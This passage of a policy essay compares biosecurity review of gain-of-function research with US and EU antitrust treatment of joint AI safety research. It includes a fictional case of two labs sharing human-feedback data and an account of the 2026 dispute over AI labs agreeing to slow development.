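| 2012 | Funding agencies screen proposals and progress reports for 15 agents and seven effects |
| 2014 | Universities and other institutions must screen too; the government pauses funding for some research on influenza, SARS and MERS |
| 2017 | The health department sets up a review of its own for research on enhanced pandemic pathogens |
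| 2024 | A new policy combines the reviews and lengthens the list to 91 agents and toxins |
| 2025 | An executive order in May leads to the suspension of "dangerous gain-of-function" projects |
| 2026 | A policy approved in July bans federal funding for seven outcomes, whatever the pathogen |

The 2014 policy gave institutions a role on the grounds that they know best what happens in their own laboratories (Federal Register (2014)). Each institution had to form a review panel of at least five people. The 2024 version required scientists and their panels to assess projects when they were proposed and throughout the research (COGR, an association of research universities). President Trump ordered a replacement on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 version was due to take effect, and the White House took more than fourteen months to approve one.

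Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger trait. The 2026 policy bans federal funding for the kinds it considers dangerous. Its seven outcomes closely follow the older ones and include greater harm, weaker vaccines and resistance to treatment. The larger change is that it drops the limited list of pathogens and looks at the potential consequences of the work (Cobb, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, 2026). Everyone from the scientist to the funding agency must certify that a project is not in a prohibited category, and an independent body will examine doubtful cases (ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026).

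Dropping the list makes a surprising project less likely to escape review, but leaves more to judgement. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on scientists' reactions. The same report says that all 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain suspended, and that about half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. Agencies were due to implement the policy in mid-November 2026. ASPR has promised more details of the independent body but has not yet posted any reviews by it.

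### Four reviews

The health department's own review, set up in 2017, is the only part of the system with a public record of individual decisions. ASPR's *Research Reviews* lists all four projects reviewed. Two were flu-transmission projects that NIH had first funded in 2013. The reviewers accepted both in 2018 or soon after, on condition that the scientists made changes. They found the other two, from 2019 and 2024, unacceptable as proposed, and NIAID did not fund the risky parts.

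NIH was meanwhile supporting roughly 200 to 300 projects a year that involved the 15 listed agents and toxins, officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress (GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026)). Four referrals over about six and a half years amount to fewer than 2% of the projects running in a typical year. A low figure was to be expected, since most work on a listed toxin could never start a pandemic. But agencies may also have failed to refer projects they should have, and critics say they did. GAO found in 2023 that the department needed a written standard for "reasonably anticipated" so that staff would refer similar projects consistently (Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*). By December 2025 the department still hadn't acted on this.

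An auditor cannot calculate how many dangerous projects the screen missed, because nobody knows how many there were. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that definitively came from this kind of research, although some raised the possibility for COVID-19. Experts also disagree about the benefits years later. When GAO asked eight of them whether gain-of-function research of concern had helped produce vaccines and treatments for specific viruses, they split four to four.

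### Do reviewers agree?

If experienced reviewers give the same project very different ratings, at least some of them are wrong. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, tested for such disagreement among 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students. They used a form adapted from the government's guide and four real projects from iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms. Between 8 and 11 experts rated each project's risk from 1 to 5.

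On some projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five possible scores. They varied as much as the students' did. The experts' estimates of how much of synthetic biology could count as dual use research of concern ranged from 3% to 100%.

Greene and colleagues then offered eight possible precautions, from extra training to stopping the project. Two experts chosen at random agreed on 60% of them on average. They agreed 81% of the time about the drastic options, modifying or stopping the project, because few experts wanted either. On the other six they agreed 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they had answered at random.

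Two of eight experts would have stopped a project that used insects to deliver a protective virus to crops. If a quarter of all experts think so, the chance that a panel of five contains none of them is

(1 − 2/8)⁵ ≈ 24%

One of eight would have stopped a project on producing psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, and the same calculation gives 51%. So whether anybody on the panel raises the objection can depend on who is on it.

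These figures probably overstate the disagreement in real reviews. The experts worked alone and could not question the scientists, and Greene and colleagues had picked projects that were neither plainly safe nor plainly dangerous. But proposals for joint AI research are also likely to reach the lawyers only when they are borderline.

Two smaller findings are just as relevant to questionnaire design. The students rated each project before and after working through the official guide's questions about harms and benefits, and on average their ratings did not change. The project with the lowest average rating was a fungus meant to kill cockroaches more effectively. The competition's organisers regard it as a near miss, and it led them to add new rules in 2019. It was another pest-control project, and again the danger was what the method might do in a different organism.

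### What a list would have caught

All four of those projects fell outside the official lists, so no policy in force before 2026 would have required a formal review of them. The 2012 policy would not have covered the case that started the debate either. Its 15 agents included smallpox but not mousepox, so researchers repeating Jackson and Ramshaw's experiment could have answered no at the first step and carried on. The policy would have flagged the H5N1 work at all three steps, or at least at the first two. A list works well on projects that resemble earlier cases and state their aims openly.

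An AI version would probably work the same way. Suppose lawyers had listed sensitive joint projects in early 2023, with RLHF in mind. They would surely have included human preference data and reward models, and after *Let's Verify Step by Step* that May they might have added step-by-step labels. They would have had less reason to include reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which DeepSeek later used for R1. Listing effects, as biologists do alongside agents, would have helped more. An entry such as "makes people prefer the model's answers" would cover a method nobody had thought of yet, but it would also flag much else.

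Cases from biology also give good reason to review a project more than once. No reviewer of the mousepox proposal could have been expected to object, but a reviewer of the first results could have objected. A review of the H5N1 proposal could have caught the problem, while the review of the manuscripts came too late to change the experiments. Nobody has run a controlled comparison of one review against several, so the argument rests on cases like these. It applies well to human feedback, since a single review in 2017 would have missed the much stronger evidence of 2020 and 2022.

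Repeating the review is less useful if the members of a joint project have already shared everything. A journal can still withhold a paper if its results turn out to be unexpectedly dangerous, but a company cannot take back what its rival's engineers have learned. The later reviews would have to come before each new exchange of data, code or staff.

### Rare misuse and ordinary use

Biosecurity reviewers assess whether a hostile stranger could turn a finding into a weapon, a rare event that the scientists nearly always hope won't happen. With an AI safety technique, the question is whether companies will put it to ordinary commercial use, which the companies doing the research may welcome. A biologist who overlooks a danger has usually made an honest mistake, but a company that plays down the commercial value of a joint project may have a motive, so its lawyers have more reason to want an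 outside opinion.

Patterson noted that most life-science research could conceivably be misused, and screening was meant to find the small subset that could easily be misused to cause serious harm. But most practical alignment research has some commercial use, so there may be no small subset to find. A reviewer would have to estimate the size of the gain, which is what biologists' ratings are worst at predicting. Biology also offers little guidance on timing, since reviewers ask whether misuse is possible and seldom ask when it would happen.

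Reviewers of AI research do have one advantage over biosecurity panels, which may never learn whether they were right because the disasters they feared might not have happened anyway. Whether a technique improves an AI product becomes clear within a few years, and often within months, so companies could score their reviewers' forecasts and find out which reviewers predict well.

When biologists worry about a finding, they consider sharing the details with only a few trusted people, as the advisory board first proposed for H5N1. But when rival companies fund research together, keeping a result among a few members is the competition problem, and publishing it would let smaller firms outside the group catch up.

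## How antitrust law judges joint research whose value appears later

Rivals don't break antitrust law just because their joint research turns out to be profitable. If three AI labs had run a joint project on human feedback and all three had ended up with better and cheaper assistants, their lawyers would have used that as their main defence. Enforcers would worry that the labs had stopped competing to innovate, or that people at the project's meetings had also agreed on prices and release dates. So a lawyer who correctly predicts that a safety technique will become a capability advance still has to ask how the agreement affects competition between the labs.

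### What counts as harm

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute on agreements between companies, bans unreasonable restraints of trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those that fix prices, automatically, or "per se". They judge nearly all joint research under the rule of reason, which has up to four steps. Judge Gregg Costa (2021) laid out these steps in *Impax Lab v. FTC* for the federal appeals court that covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The challenger must first show that the agreement harmed competition or could have done so. The companies must then show that it also helped competition. The challenger may answer that a less restrictive agreement would have helped just as much. If that fails, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

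In their *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* (2000), the US Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice considered most joint research good for competition, because companies that combine know-how can bring out better products sooner. Their main concern was that members might gain the ability or incentive to cut back on research, for example by slowing its pace. They worried more when the members already earned secure profits from a product that the research might undermine, and when only firms with special assets could do the research. Few firms could do human-feedback research on large models in 2022, but before ChatGPT hardly anyone had chatbot profits to protect. Google is arguably the exception, since a good chatbot might take customers from its search engine.

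The guidelines did not cover harm that a collaboration may do to companies outside it, though the agencies said they might still sue over such harm. This gap matters for AI, where outsiders could be harmed the most.

The agencies were warier of members sharing prices, costs and strategic plans than of members sharing technology, which may be essential to a research project. They were also warier of members sharing current plans than old ones. As one precaution, they suggested keeping marketing staff out of a research collaboration.

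Calling a project "safety research" gives it little protection. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. In an unsigned answer in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one antitrust expert on a panel thought the case arguably prevents agencies from weighing benefits unrelated to competition against competitive harm.

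If that expert is right, the capability gains that worry safety researchers would be the best part of their employer's antitrust defence of a joint project. The project's commercial gains count in its favour, but the accidents it prevents may not, unless the lawyers can present greater safety as better quality for customers.

None of this would excuse a plain agreement among labs to slow down. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have sought an exemption for such agreements, and the Trump administration called their request "moat-digging".

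### Judging the bargain on the day it was made

US courts have several times had to decide whether events after an agreement can make it lawful or unlawful. The usual starting point is *Polk Bros., Inc. v. Forest City Enterprises, Inc.* (1985), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Polk Bros. sold appliances and furniture, and Forest City sold building materials and tools. They agreed to share a building near Chicago, and each promised not to sell the other's main goods there. The stores opened in 1975. Seven years later, Forest City's new managers wanted to sell large appliances and declared the promise invalid. The lower court agreed, treating the promise as an automatically illegal division of the market.

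Judge Frank Easterbrook disagreed. He compared the promise to a salesman's promise not to compete with his employer after he leaves. Once he has left, the promise only restricts competition, but without it the employer might never have trained him or shown him the customer lists. Easterbrook wrote that "the aftermath is the wrong focus". A court should ask whether the agreement promoted productivity when the parties adopted it. If it arguably did, the court applies the rule of reason.

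That reasoning suits joint research well, since companies share know-how more freely if they have some assurance about how the others will use it. But Easterbrook used the date only to choose the test. A project that passes still faces the rule of reason, and he did not say that a court must ignore later events at that stage. Daniel Sweat, in *Deslandes v. McDonald's*, argues that Easterbrook himself contradicted *Polk Bros.* in 2023, in a case about promises by McDonald's restaurants not to hire one another's workers. That dispute concerns which test applies to side agreements, not the date.

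The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama, took the idea further in *Valley Drug v. Geneva* (2003). Abbott held a patent on a form of the drug terazosin and was paying Geneva $4.5 million a month to keep its generic version off the market. In September 1998 a court held the patent invalid. Buyers of the drug then argued that Abbott had never had any right to exclude Geneva, so the deal was simply a payment not to compete.

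The judges rejected this use of hindsight. They wrote that courts must judge whether an agreement was reasonable as of the time the parties entered into it, and no court had yet struck down the patent when Abbott and Geneva made their deal. The judges' main reason was that nobody can reliably forecast the outcome of patent litigation, and companies would stop settling cases if they had to pay triple damages for guessing wrong. The same reasoning could apply to research, whose results are at least as hard to forecast.

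In *Impax*, a drug company defended an agreement by pointing to its later effects. Impax had a generic version of the painkiller Opana ER ready in 2010. A settlement with the drug's maker, Endo, delayed the generic until January 2013, and Endo eventually paid Impax $102 million. Endo later won more patents and then withdrew its new version of the drug over safety concerns, which left Impax's generic as the only one on sale. Impax argued that the deal had turned out well for patients. The court held that an agreement's effect on competition is assessed as of the time the parties adopted it, and upheld the FTC's finding against Impax.

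By this reasoning, if a technique from a joint safety project unexpectedly succeeded, its success would not prove that the original agreement was reasonable or unreasonable, even if the technique had millions of happy users.

The rule is less secure than the three rulings make it look. None of them concerned research, and the two drug cases were partly about keeping patent settlements possible. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected the Eleventh Circuit's general approach to such settlements, though Costa still relied on *Valley Drug* on the question of timing. These courts' rulings also don't bind judges in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based.

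When courts judge an agreement as of its date, what the companies believed then also matters. The Eleventh Circuit left open what would happen if a patent holder had known that its patent was invalid, and suggested that a very large payment might be evidence of that knowledge. Costa drew a similar inference from Endo's payments, reasoning that if Endo had been confident of winning the patent case, it would have had little reason to pay Impax so much. Lawyers could read the early budgets of a joint research project in the same way. If a company says it expects no commercial benefit but spends heavily on human ratings and insists on exclusive use of the results, its conduct is good evidence that it did expect one.

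### Twenty-five banks, then nine hundred

The FTC and Department of Justice took a different approach to timing. In section 2.4 of their guidelines, they said they would assess an agreement "as of the time of possible harm to competition", which could be when the collaboration began or later, "as appropriate". Costa quoted only the first part of this sentence to support judging the Impax settlement as of its date.

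In their example, 25 small and medium-sized banks form a network of cash machines and agree not to join any other, so that the new network has enough business to be worth launching. Several other networks are forming at the same time, and the rule does little harm. Ten years later the network has 900 banks and 60% of the cash machines in the area, and fees are rising fast. The agencies would examine the rule as it works at that point.

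The agencies did make some allowance for banks that had spent money because of the rule. They would take account of the "reasonable expectations" of members that had made large, unrecoverable investments before the agreement became harmful. This protects a member that spent $50 million on equipment because the others had promised not to leave, but not one that merely failed to foresee how successful the venture would be.

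The agencies and the courts conflict less than they seem to. A court awarding damages for a bargain struck years ago would be unfair to punish the parties for something nobody could have known at the time. An agency that wants to end a rule still binding 900 banks has to consider the rule's current effects. A joint research project can include both finished and continuing terms. Once the members have exchanged their results, there is nothing left to stop, but a promise not to do similar research alone may keep restricting them for years.

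Under the guidelines, the agencies also gave less weight to delayed benefits, because these are "less proximate and more difficult to predict", and disregarded benefits that were vague or speculative. If a lab in 2019 had justified a restriction by promising a far better assistant in a few years, the agencies would probably have given that promise little weight. However, they looked at benefits only if they first found a likely harm, so labs running a modest project with no serious restrictions did not need to predict any.

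The guidelines also offered two "safety zones", in which the agencies would not sue except in extraordinary circumstances:

- The members and their venture together had no more than 20% of any affected market. Three firms with 6% each whose venture had another 3% would be just outside, at 21%.
- For research judged by its effect on innovation, at least three independent efforts existed outside the collaboration, each with the assets and incentive to do closely similar research.

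The second zone would have suited AI safety research because it depends on how many other groups could do the work, not on what the work will be worth. It still required a judgement about which rival techniques are close substitutes. Debate and human feedback might have looked like substitutes in 2018, when both were research ideas for supervising AI, but hardly at all by 2022.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. On 23 February 2026, they asked for public comment on whether to issue new ones (Department of Justice, *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance* (2026)). Comments were due by 24 April, according to the law firm Cadwalader's *In a Once-In-A-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment* (2026). *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, describes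 the aim as updated guidelines that "promote certainty and competition". The trade group Computer & Communications Industry Association told the agencies that the withdrawal had left businesses "without meaningful regulatory certainty" (CCIA (2026)).

The agencies were still working on an update in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and no draft seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In November, most members of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel still said that guidance on AI safety cooperation would help. Several pointed to a quicker route, the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to sue over a plan the company has described. Such letters normally leave the department free to act if the project proves anticompetitive in practice, so a letter would not settle what happens if the research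 turns out to have unexpected value.

The withdrawal removed the safety zones and the agencies' written promise to consider members' expectations. It did not change the law that judges apply, because the guidelines never bound the courts.

### What a notification buys

The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 gave joint research and development some antitrust protection. Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993 and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act defines research broadly, to include theoretical analysis, experiments, the testing of engineering techniques, prototypes, and the collection and exchange of research information. Training a reward model on pooled comparisons would easily fit this definition.

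The Act does not protect most marketing agreements between members, or exchanges of prices, costs or sales figures that the research does not reasonably require. Most important for AI labs, it also does not protect agreements that limit members' research outside the project, unless members reasonably need the limit to prevent misuse of confidential information or the project's results.

For covered conduct, the Act requires courts to use the rule of reason instead of condemning the project automatically, and to consider effects on research as well as on products. This applies whether or not the members tell anyone about the project. The Act does not specify the date as of which courts should judge a project, so it does not resolve the difference between the courts and the agencies.

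The second protection requires notification. Private plaintiffs who win a US antitrust case normally recover three times their loss. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, plaintiffs who sue after the notification takes effect recover only their actual loss, plus interest and legal costs. The agencies publish a notice that names the members and describes the project's aims. To keep the protection, the members must report changes in membership within 90 days.

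Notification is worth most when a project does far better than expected. If *H* is the loss that a court finds, the members owe about 3*H* without a notification and about *H* with one, ignoring interest and fees. If they expect any harm to customers to be at most $10 million, notification seems to save them at most $20 million, and a cautious lawyer might not think that worth a public notice. If the technique turns out to be a hundred times as valuable and the harm grows in proportion, the loss is $1 billion and notification saves $2 billion. But the deadline to notify passes in the first three months, long before anyone knows how valuable the technique will be.

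Notification covers only conduct within its scope, so a notice about "evaluating model honesty" might not cover a project that had drifted into building reward models for customer service. Members can file additional notices, but only if they recognize that the project has changed. Notification also doesn't make an unreasonable agreement lawful or stop the government from suing to end it. By the late 1990s, relatively few research ventures had sought the Act's protection.

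### The European clock

Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Article 101(3) exempts those that meet four conditions. An exempt agreement must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain only restrictions that the benefit requires, and leave real competition in the market. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their agreements qualify.

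The European Commission, which enforces these rules, dealt with timing more directly in its 2004 guidelines than any US authority has. It assesses an agreement on the facts at any given point in time, and the exemption lasts only as long as the agreement meets all four conditions. A restriction that was lawful in one year can therefore become unlawful later, even if the contract stays the same.

The Commission made two allowances. The first, for money already spent, takes account of the risk the parties faced and the time they need to recover their investment. A restriction may therefore remain lawful for that long, even if it would look excessive once the risk has passed. This is a firmer commitment than the US agencies' "reasonable expectations" because it includes a measure of how long the protection should last.

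The other allowance is for steps that companies cannot undo. The Commission's example is two companies that each abandon their own research project and pool their efforts. Reviving an abandoned project may be impossible, so the Commission judges the decision to abandon on the facts at the time the companies carried it out. If enough other companies had competing projects at that time, the decision remains lawful even if all those projects later fail. But if the two companies also agreed to sell or license the results together, the Commission can reassess that agreement as the market changes.

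A separate EU regulation, the research and development block exemption, spares many companies this analysis. The current version took effect in July 2023 and runs until mid-2035. Companies that already compete in the relevant products or technologies qualify only if their combined market share was no more than 25% when they signed. Companies that do not compete, which can include rivals working on an entirely new product, face no market-share limit when they sign. The exemption covers the research itself and, if the companies exploit the results together, seven more years from the first sale of a resulting product in the EU. After that, it continues only while their combined share stays at or below 25%. If their share later rises above 25%, the exemption lasts two more calendar years.

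For a product first sold in January 2027, the seven years would end in January 2034. Members that qualified at the start would keep the exemption until then, even if their product took 80% of the market, as long as they met the other conditions. For example, all members must have full access to the final results and be free to do research in the same field once the project ends. The Commission can withdraw the exemption from an agreement, for instance if the agreement substantially restricts competition in research in the field.

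A draft of the 2023 regulation would have required at least three comparable rival research efforts before companies working on entirely new products could qualify for the exemption, much like the US safety zone. The Commission dropped that condition, so companies do not have to identify rival projects that may be secret. But the condition might have caught an agreement among the only labs able to do a type of research, and regulators must now address such agreements by withdrawing the exemption case by case.

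### If the result is worth a hundred times the forecast

The two systems give different answers when a project's output proves far more valuable than anyone expected.

| Issue | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Date for judging the original bargain | Date of the agreement, in the three appeals courts' rulings | Any time, on the facts as they then stand |
| Restrictions still in force | Agencies' 2000 guidelines allowed reassessment; now withdrawn | Commission can reassess them |
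| Research the members have abandoned | No special rule | Judged as of when they abandoned it |
| Money already spent | "Reasonable expectations", in the withdrawn guidelines | Time needed to recover the investment |
| Fixed period of protection | None | Research period plus seven years from first sale, within limits |
| Private damages | Triple, or actual loss after notification | Actual loss |

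A European company can lose its exemption because its project was too successful, but it knows roughly how long it is protected. An American company has a stronger argument that its original agreement can't be reopened, but it has no fixed period of protection, and a large success increases any damages it owes. Europe doesn't have triple damages, but violations there can still be expensive because the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

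In both systems, the danger comes mostly from restrictions that remain in force after a technique proves unexpectedly valuable. Lawyers can limit these restrictions without predicting the technique's value. They can let each member continue its own research, set an early end date for any exclusivity, and require a fresh review if the results pass a stated threshold, such as first use in a paid product.

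The four predictions are therefore not equally important to a competition lawyer. Whether a technique will improve products matters less than researchers tend to assume, because improvement counts in the project's favour. The lawyer needs to compare human feedback with debate only to decide whether they are close substitutes. The size of the gain matters more, since it affects the members' future market shares and the damages they may owe. Timing matters in the US chiefly because the agencies discounted distant benefits. In the EU, the seven years of protection begin with the first sale, so a product that arrives five years late still gets all seven.

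Since both systems give some weight to what the members reasonably expected, written forecasts from the start of a project are valuable evidence. But a forecast of what a technique will earn is strategic information that rivals should not exchange. The members would do better to give their forecasts separately to outside lawyers, who can keep them sealed, than to agree on one figure together.

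## A worked case: a joint human-feedback project judged in 2019, 2022 and 2026

In this fictional case, two rival AI labs, Alder and Birch, agree in October 2019 to study how models can learn from human preferences. They describe the work as safety research in their contract. They will share the code they write and the human comparisons they pay for, and publish the results together. Each remains free to do any research on its own, including on the same method. Neither sells a language model in 2019. By March 2022 both sell developers access to one, and by late 2026 each has one of the most popular assistants.

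### October 2019

If a lawyer had asked the researchers what the method could do, the answer would have been mixed. Ziegler and colleagues' results, published the month before, were good on tone and poor on summaries. An honest researcher would have said that the method might one day help with dialogue, but would not have put a monetary value on it.

The lawyer would have found hardly any products to examine. Translation and summarising software were the nearest, along with competition in research. Under the agencies' 2000 guidelines, which were still in force, two labs with no sales fitted easily within the market-share safety zone. They might not have qualified for the safety zone for research, because in 2019 it was hard to name three other companies that cared about the method. That test is harder to meet when a method attracts less commercial interest.

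The foreseeable benefits were modest. Each lab would pay for about half the comparisons, and outsiders could read the results. The main foreseeable harms were that researchers might discuss product plans or that one lab might let its own work lapse. A sensible lawyer would have approved the project, told the staff not to discuss prices or release dates, and notified the US agencies within 90 days, because notification is inexpensive. If a researcher had predicted ChatGPT and told the lawyer, the advice would have been the same, but the notification would have seemed more urgent.

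### March 2022

By now OpenAI has published the InstructGPT paper, and the staff at Alder and Birch have probably seen similar results in their own tests. They can tell the lawyer that the method clearly improves replies to customers' requests at a small fraction of the cost of pre-training, but they still can't say how many people will want the result.

Both labs now sell access to language models, so they compete in the same market. Few other organisations can train a model large enough to compete with theirs, and fewer still have a working human-feedback system. The project's benefits and risks are both easier to prove now. The most useful training requests come from paying customers, and sharing them would show each lab what the other's customers want, so the lawyer should keep those requests out of the shared pool.

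The labs gave up almost nothing by promising to publish in 2019, but in 2022 each has a reason to hold back details. If they dropped the promise, they would be making a new agreement when they knew the method was valuable, and removing the main protection for smaller rivals. Publishing the code as well as the papers would be better still, given how much trouble Huang and colleagues later had reconstructing OpenAI's code.

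So the work can continue with conditions. The original agreement is safe in the US, at least under the three appeals court rulings that an agreement is judged as of the date it was made.

### December 2026

The code that Alder and Birch shared in 2019 is now worth almost nothing, because Ai2 gives away better code. But the researchers would have to tell the lawyer that the subject of the contract has grown. In 2019, "learning from human preferences" meant a small experiment on a finished model. Developers now use preferences, written principles and AI judges throughout the later stages of training, so that phrase could cover much of how each lab makes its main product.

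The relevant markets are consumer assistants, access for developers, and agents that do office work and programming. Both labs are among the few leaders, and the safety zones are gone. Pooling new comparisons would save less than it once did, because AI judges can supply many of them. It would also reveal more, because a lab's latest comparisons show what it is trying to improve next. The lawyer would probably let the labs keep the data they already have, end the exchange of new data, and suggest a narrower project, such as testing each other's models.

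The advice has become stricter, mostly because of what the two labs now sell. If human feedback had proved useless and some other method had made Alder and Birch market leaders, a lawyer in 2026 would be just as wary of letting them pool their current training data.

### One extra promise

Now change one term. In the 2019 contract, each lab also promises not to pursue the method alone.

Some made-up probabilities show what the promise does. Suppose each lab, working by itself, has a 40% chance of producing a method that customers will pay for within two years. If both try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

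1 − (0.6 × 0.6) = 64%

Suppose the joint project, with pooled labels and code, has a 50% chance of success. With the promise in force, it is the only attempt, so customers' chance of getting the improvement falls from 64% to 50%. Without the promise, each lab can also keep a smaller effort of its own. If each separate effort has a 20% chance, the total is 1 − (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8), or 68%. Separate efforts with about a 15% chance each would match the original 64%. If both labs drop their own work anyway, the chance is still 50%.

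If the improvement is worth $10 million to customers, the promise costs them an expected $1.4 million. If it is worth $1 billion, the expected cost is $140 million. A forecast that is wrong by a factor of a hundred makes the estimated harm wrong by the same factor, but the promise still harms customers.

A different forecast could justify the promise. If each lab had only a 10% chance of success alone, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 19%, and a joint project with a 50% chance would be a great improvement even with the promise. The lawyer therefore most needs the researchers to estimate what each lab would have done without the deal. A lab that had no plans to pursue the method alone gives up little by promising not to, so if a partner insists on the promise, the lawyer should suspect that somebody did have plans.

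The best defence of the promise is that neither lab would share its labels if the other could use them to get ahead in private. Judge Easterbrook's reasoning in *Polk Bros.* gives that argument some weight. But a narrower term would usually be enough, such as a rule that neither lab may use the shared labels in a product before the joint paper appears. With a flat ban on separate work, the labs would probably lose the protection of the 1984 Act on joint research and be exposed to triple damages. In Europe, the block exemption would not allow the promise to continue after the joint work ends.

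The date of the judgment matters more if the project includes the promise. In 2019 a court would probably have weighed the promise under the rule of reason, as part of a genuine research project. In March 2022 researchers at both labs would have known that it was keeping a valuable improvement out of separate products. If it were still in force in 2026, it would look much like the cash-machine rule that bound 900 banks.

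### What rivals have done together

Real labs have come close to the first version of the contract. The 2017 paper on human preferences was joint work by OpenAI and DeepMind staff, although neither was selling a language model at the time.

More recent cooperation has been more limited. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, counts the restriction to public models as a possible weakness, and Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that the labs may have feared scrutiny from regulators if they tested unreleased ones. A competition lawyer could easily approve the exercise, because anybody can use a public model and each lab kept its training data and methods to itself. Test results can still help a rival fix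 its product, but that helps the rival's customers too.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also share some safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that has published few details of how this works. Its director, Chris Meserole, recently testified that members had been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. Judging by the public descriptions, none of these arrangements pools preference data or reward models the way Alder and Birch did.

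In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not think it had to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before starting to give people confidence in its safety work. He was responding to a proposal much more ambitious than joint testing.

### The dispute over slowing down

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. He asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded publicly the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued the four companies in a California federal court on behalf of a proposed class of paying customers. They claim that the leaders' public exchange was part of an illegal agreement that makes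 subscriptions less valuable (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). To win, they will have to show that the companies agreed on something, and four people endorsing an idea in public may not be enough.

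The request for an exemption was unpopular in Washington. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said in a personal opinion that companies seeking both new regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted barriers to entry, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration raised the same objection in its "moat-digging" remark, which Law360 reported. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". Senator Josh Hawley said he would never agree to an exemption.

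On 23 July, before any of this, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two members of the House introduced a narrower proposal, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. It would protect companies that share information or help one another against six kinds of risk, including weapons development, theft of models by countries such as China, and the loss of people's ability to oversee or disable an AI system. It would also protect agreed delays if the companies notified the Justice Department first. At one point in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

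In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published its panel's answers on whether rivals who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities need special protection. Most of the antitrust experts opposed an exemption but wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The Chamber did not say how many people answered.

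Most of this dispute concerns agreements to slow down, not joint research. Courts normally treat an agreement among rivals to limit output as illegal in itself, and a pause in development looks a lot like one. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments and ways to check compliance, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement. Alder and Birch's promise not to work alone belongs with these cases because it is a small slowdown agreement about one method, but their original contract does not.

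Officials have said less about ordinary joint research. Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in April that he wanted America to be an AI "giant" but did not want companies to break the rules on sharing information (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). A senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*).

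### What each proposal assumes about safety research

The Schiff–Banks bill relies most heavily on separating safety from capability. To use its protection, companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of addressing the listed risks. Research on human feedback could hardly pass, since Ziegler and colleagues had said that it mattered for capability. Even the bill's leading example may not qualify, because a company that stops Chinese labs from copying its model protects its sales as well as national security.

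One provision of the bill would work without a forecast. It would require companies to have internal controls on using what they receive for other purposes. These controls suit data well, because labs can share harmlessness comparisons without helpfulness ones, and an auditor could check which files went into a product. But an engineer who has learned to keep reinforcement learning stable can't forget it when working on the next assistant, so the controls are a poor fit for know-how.

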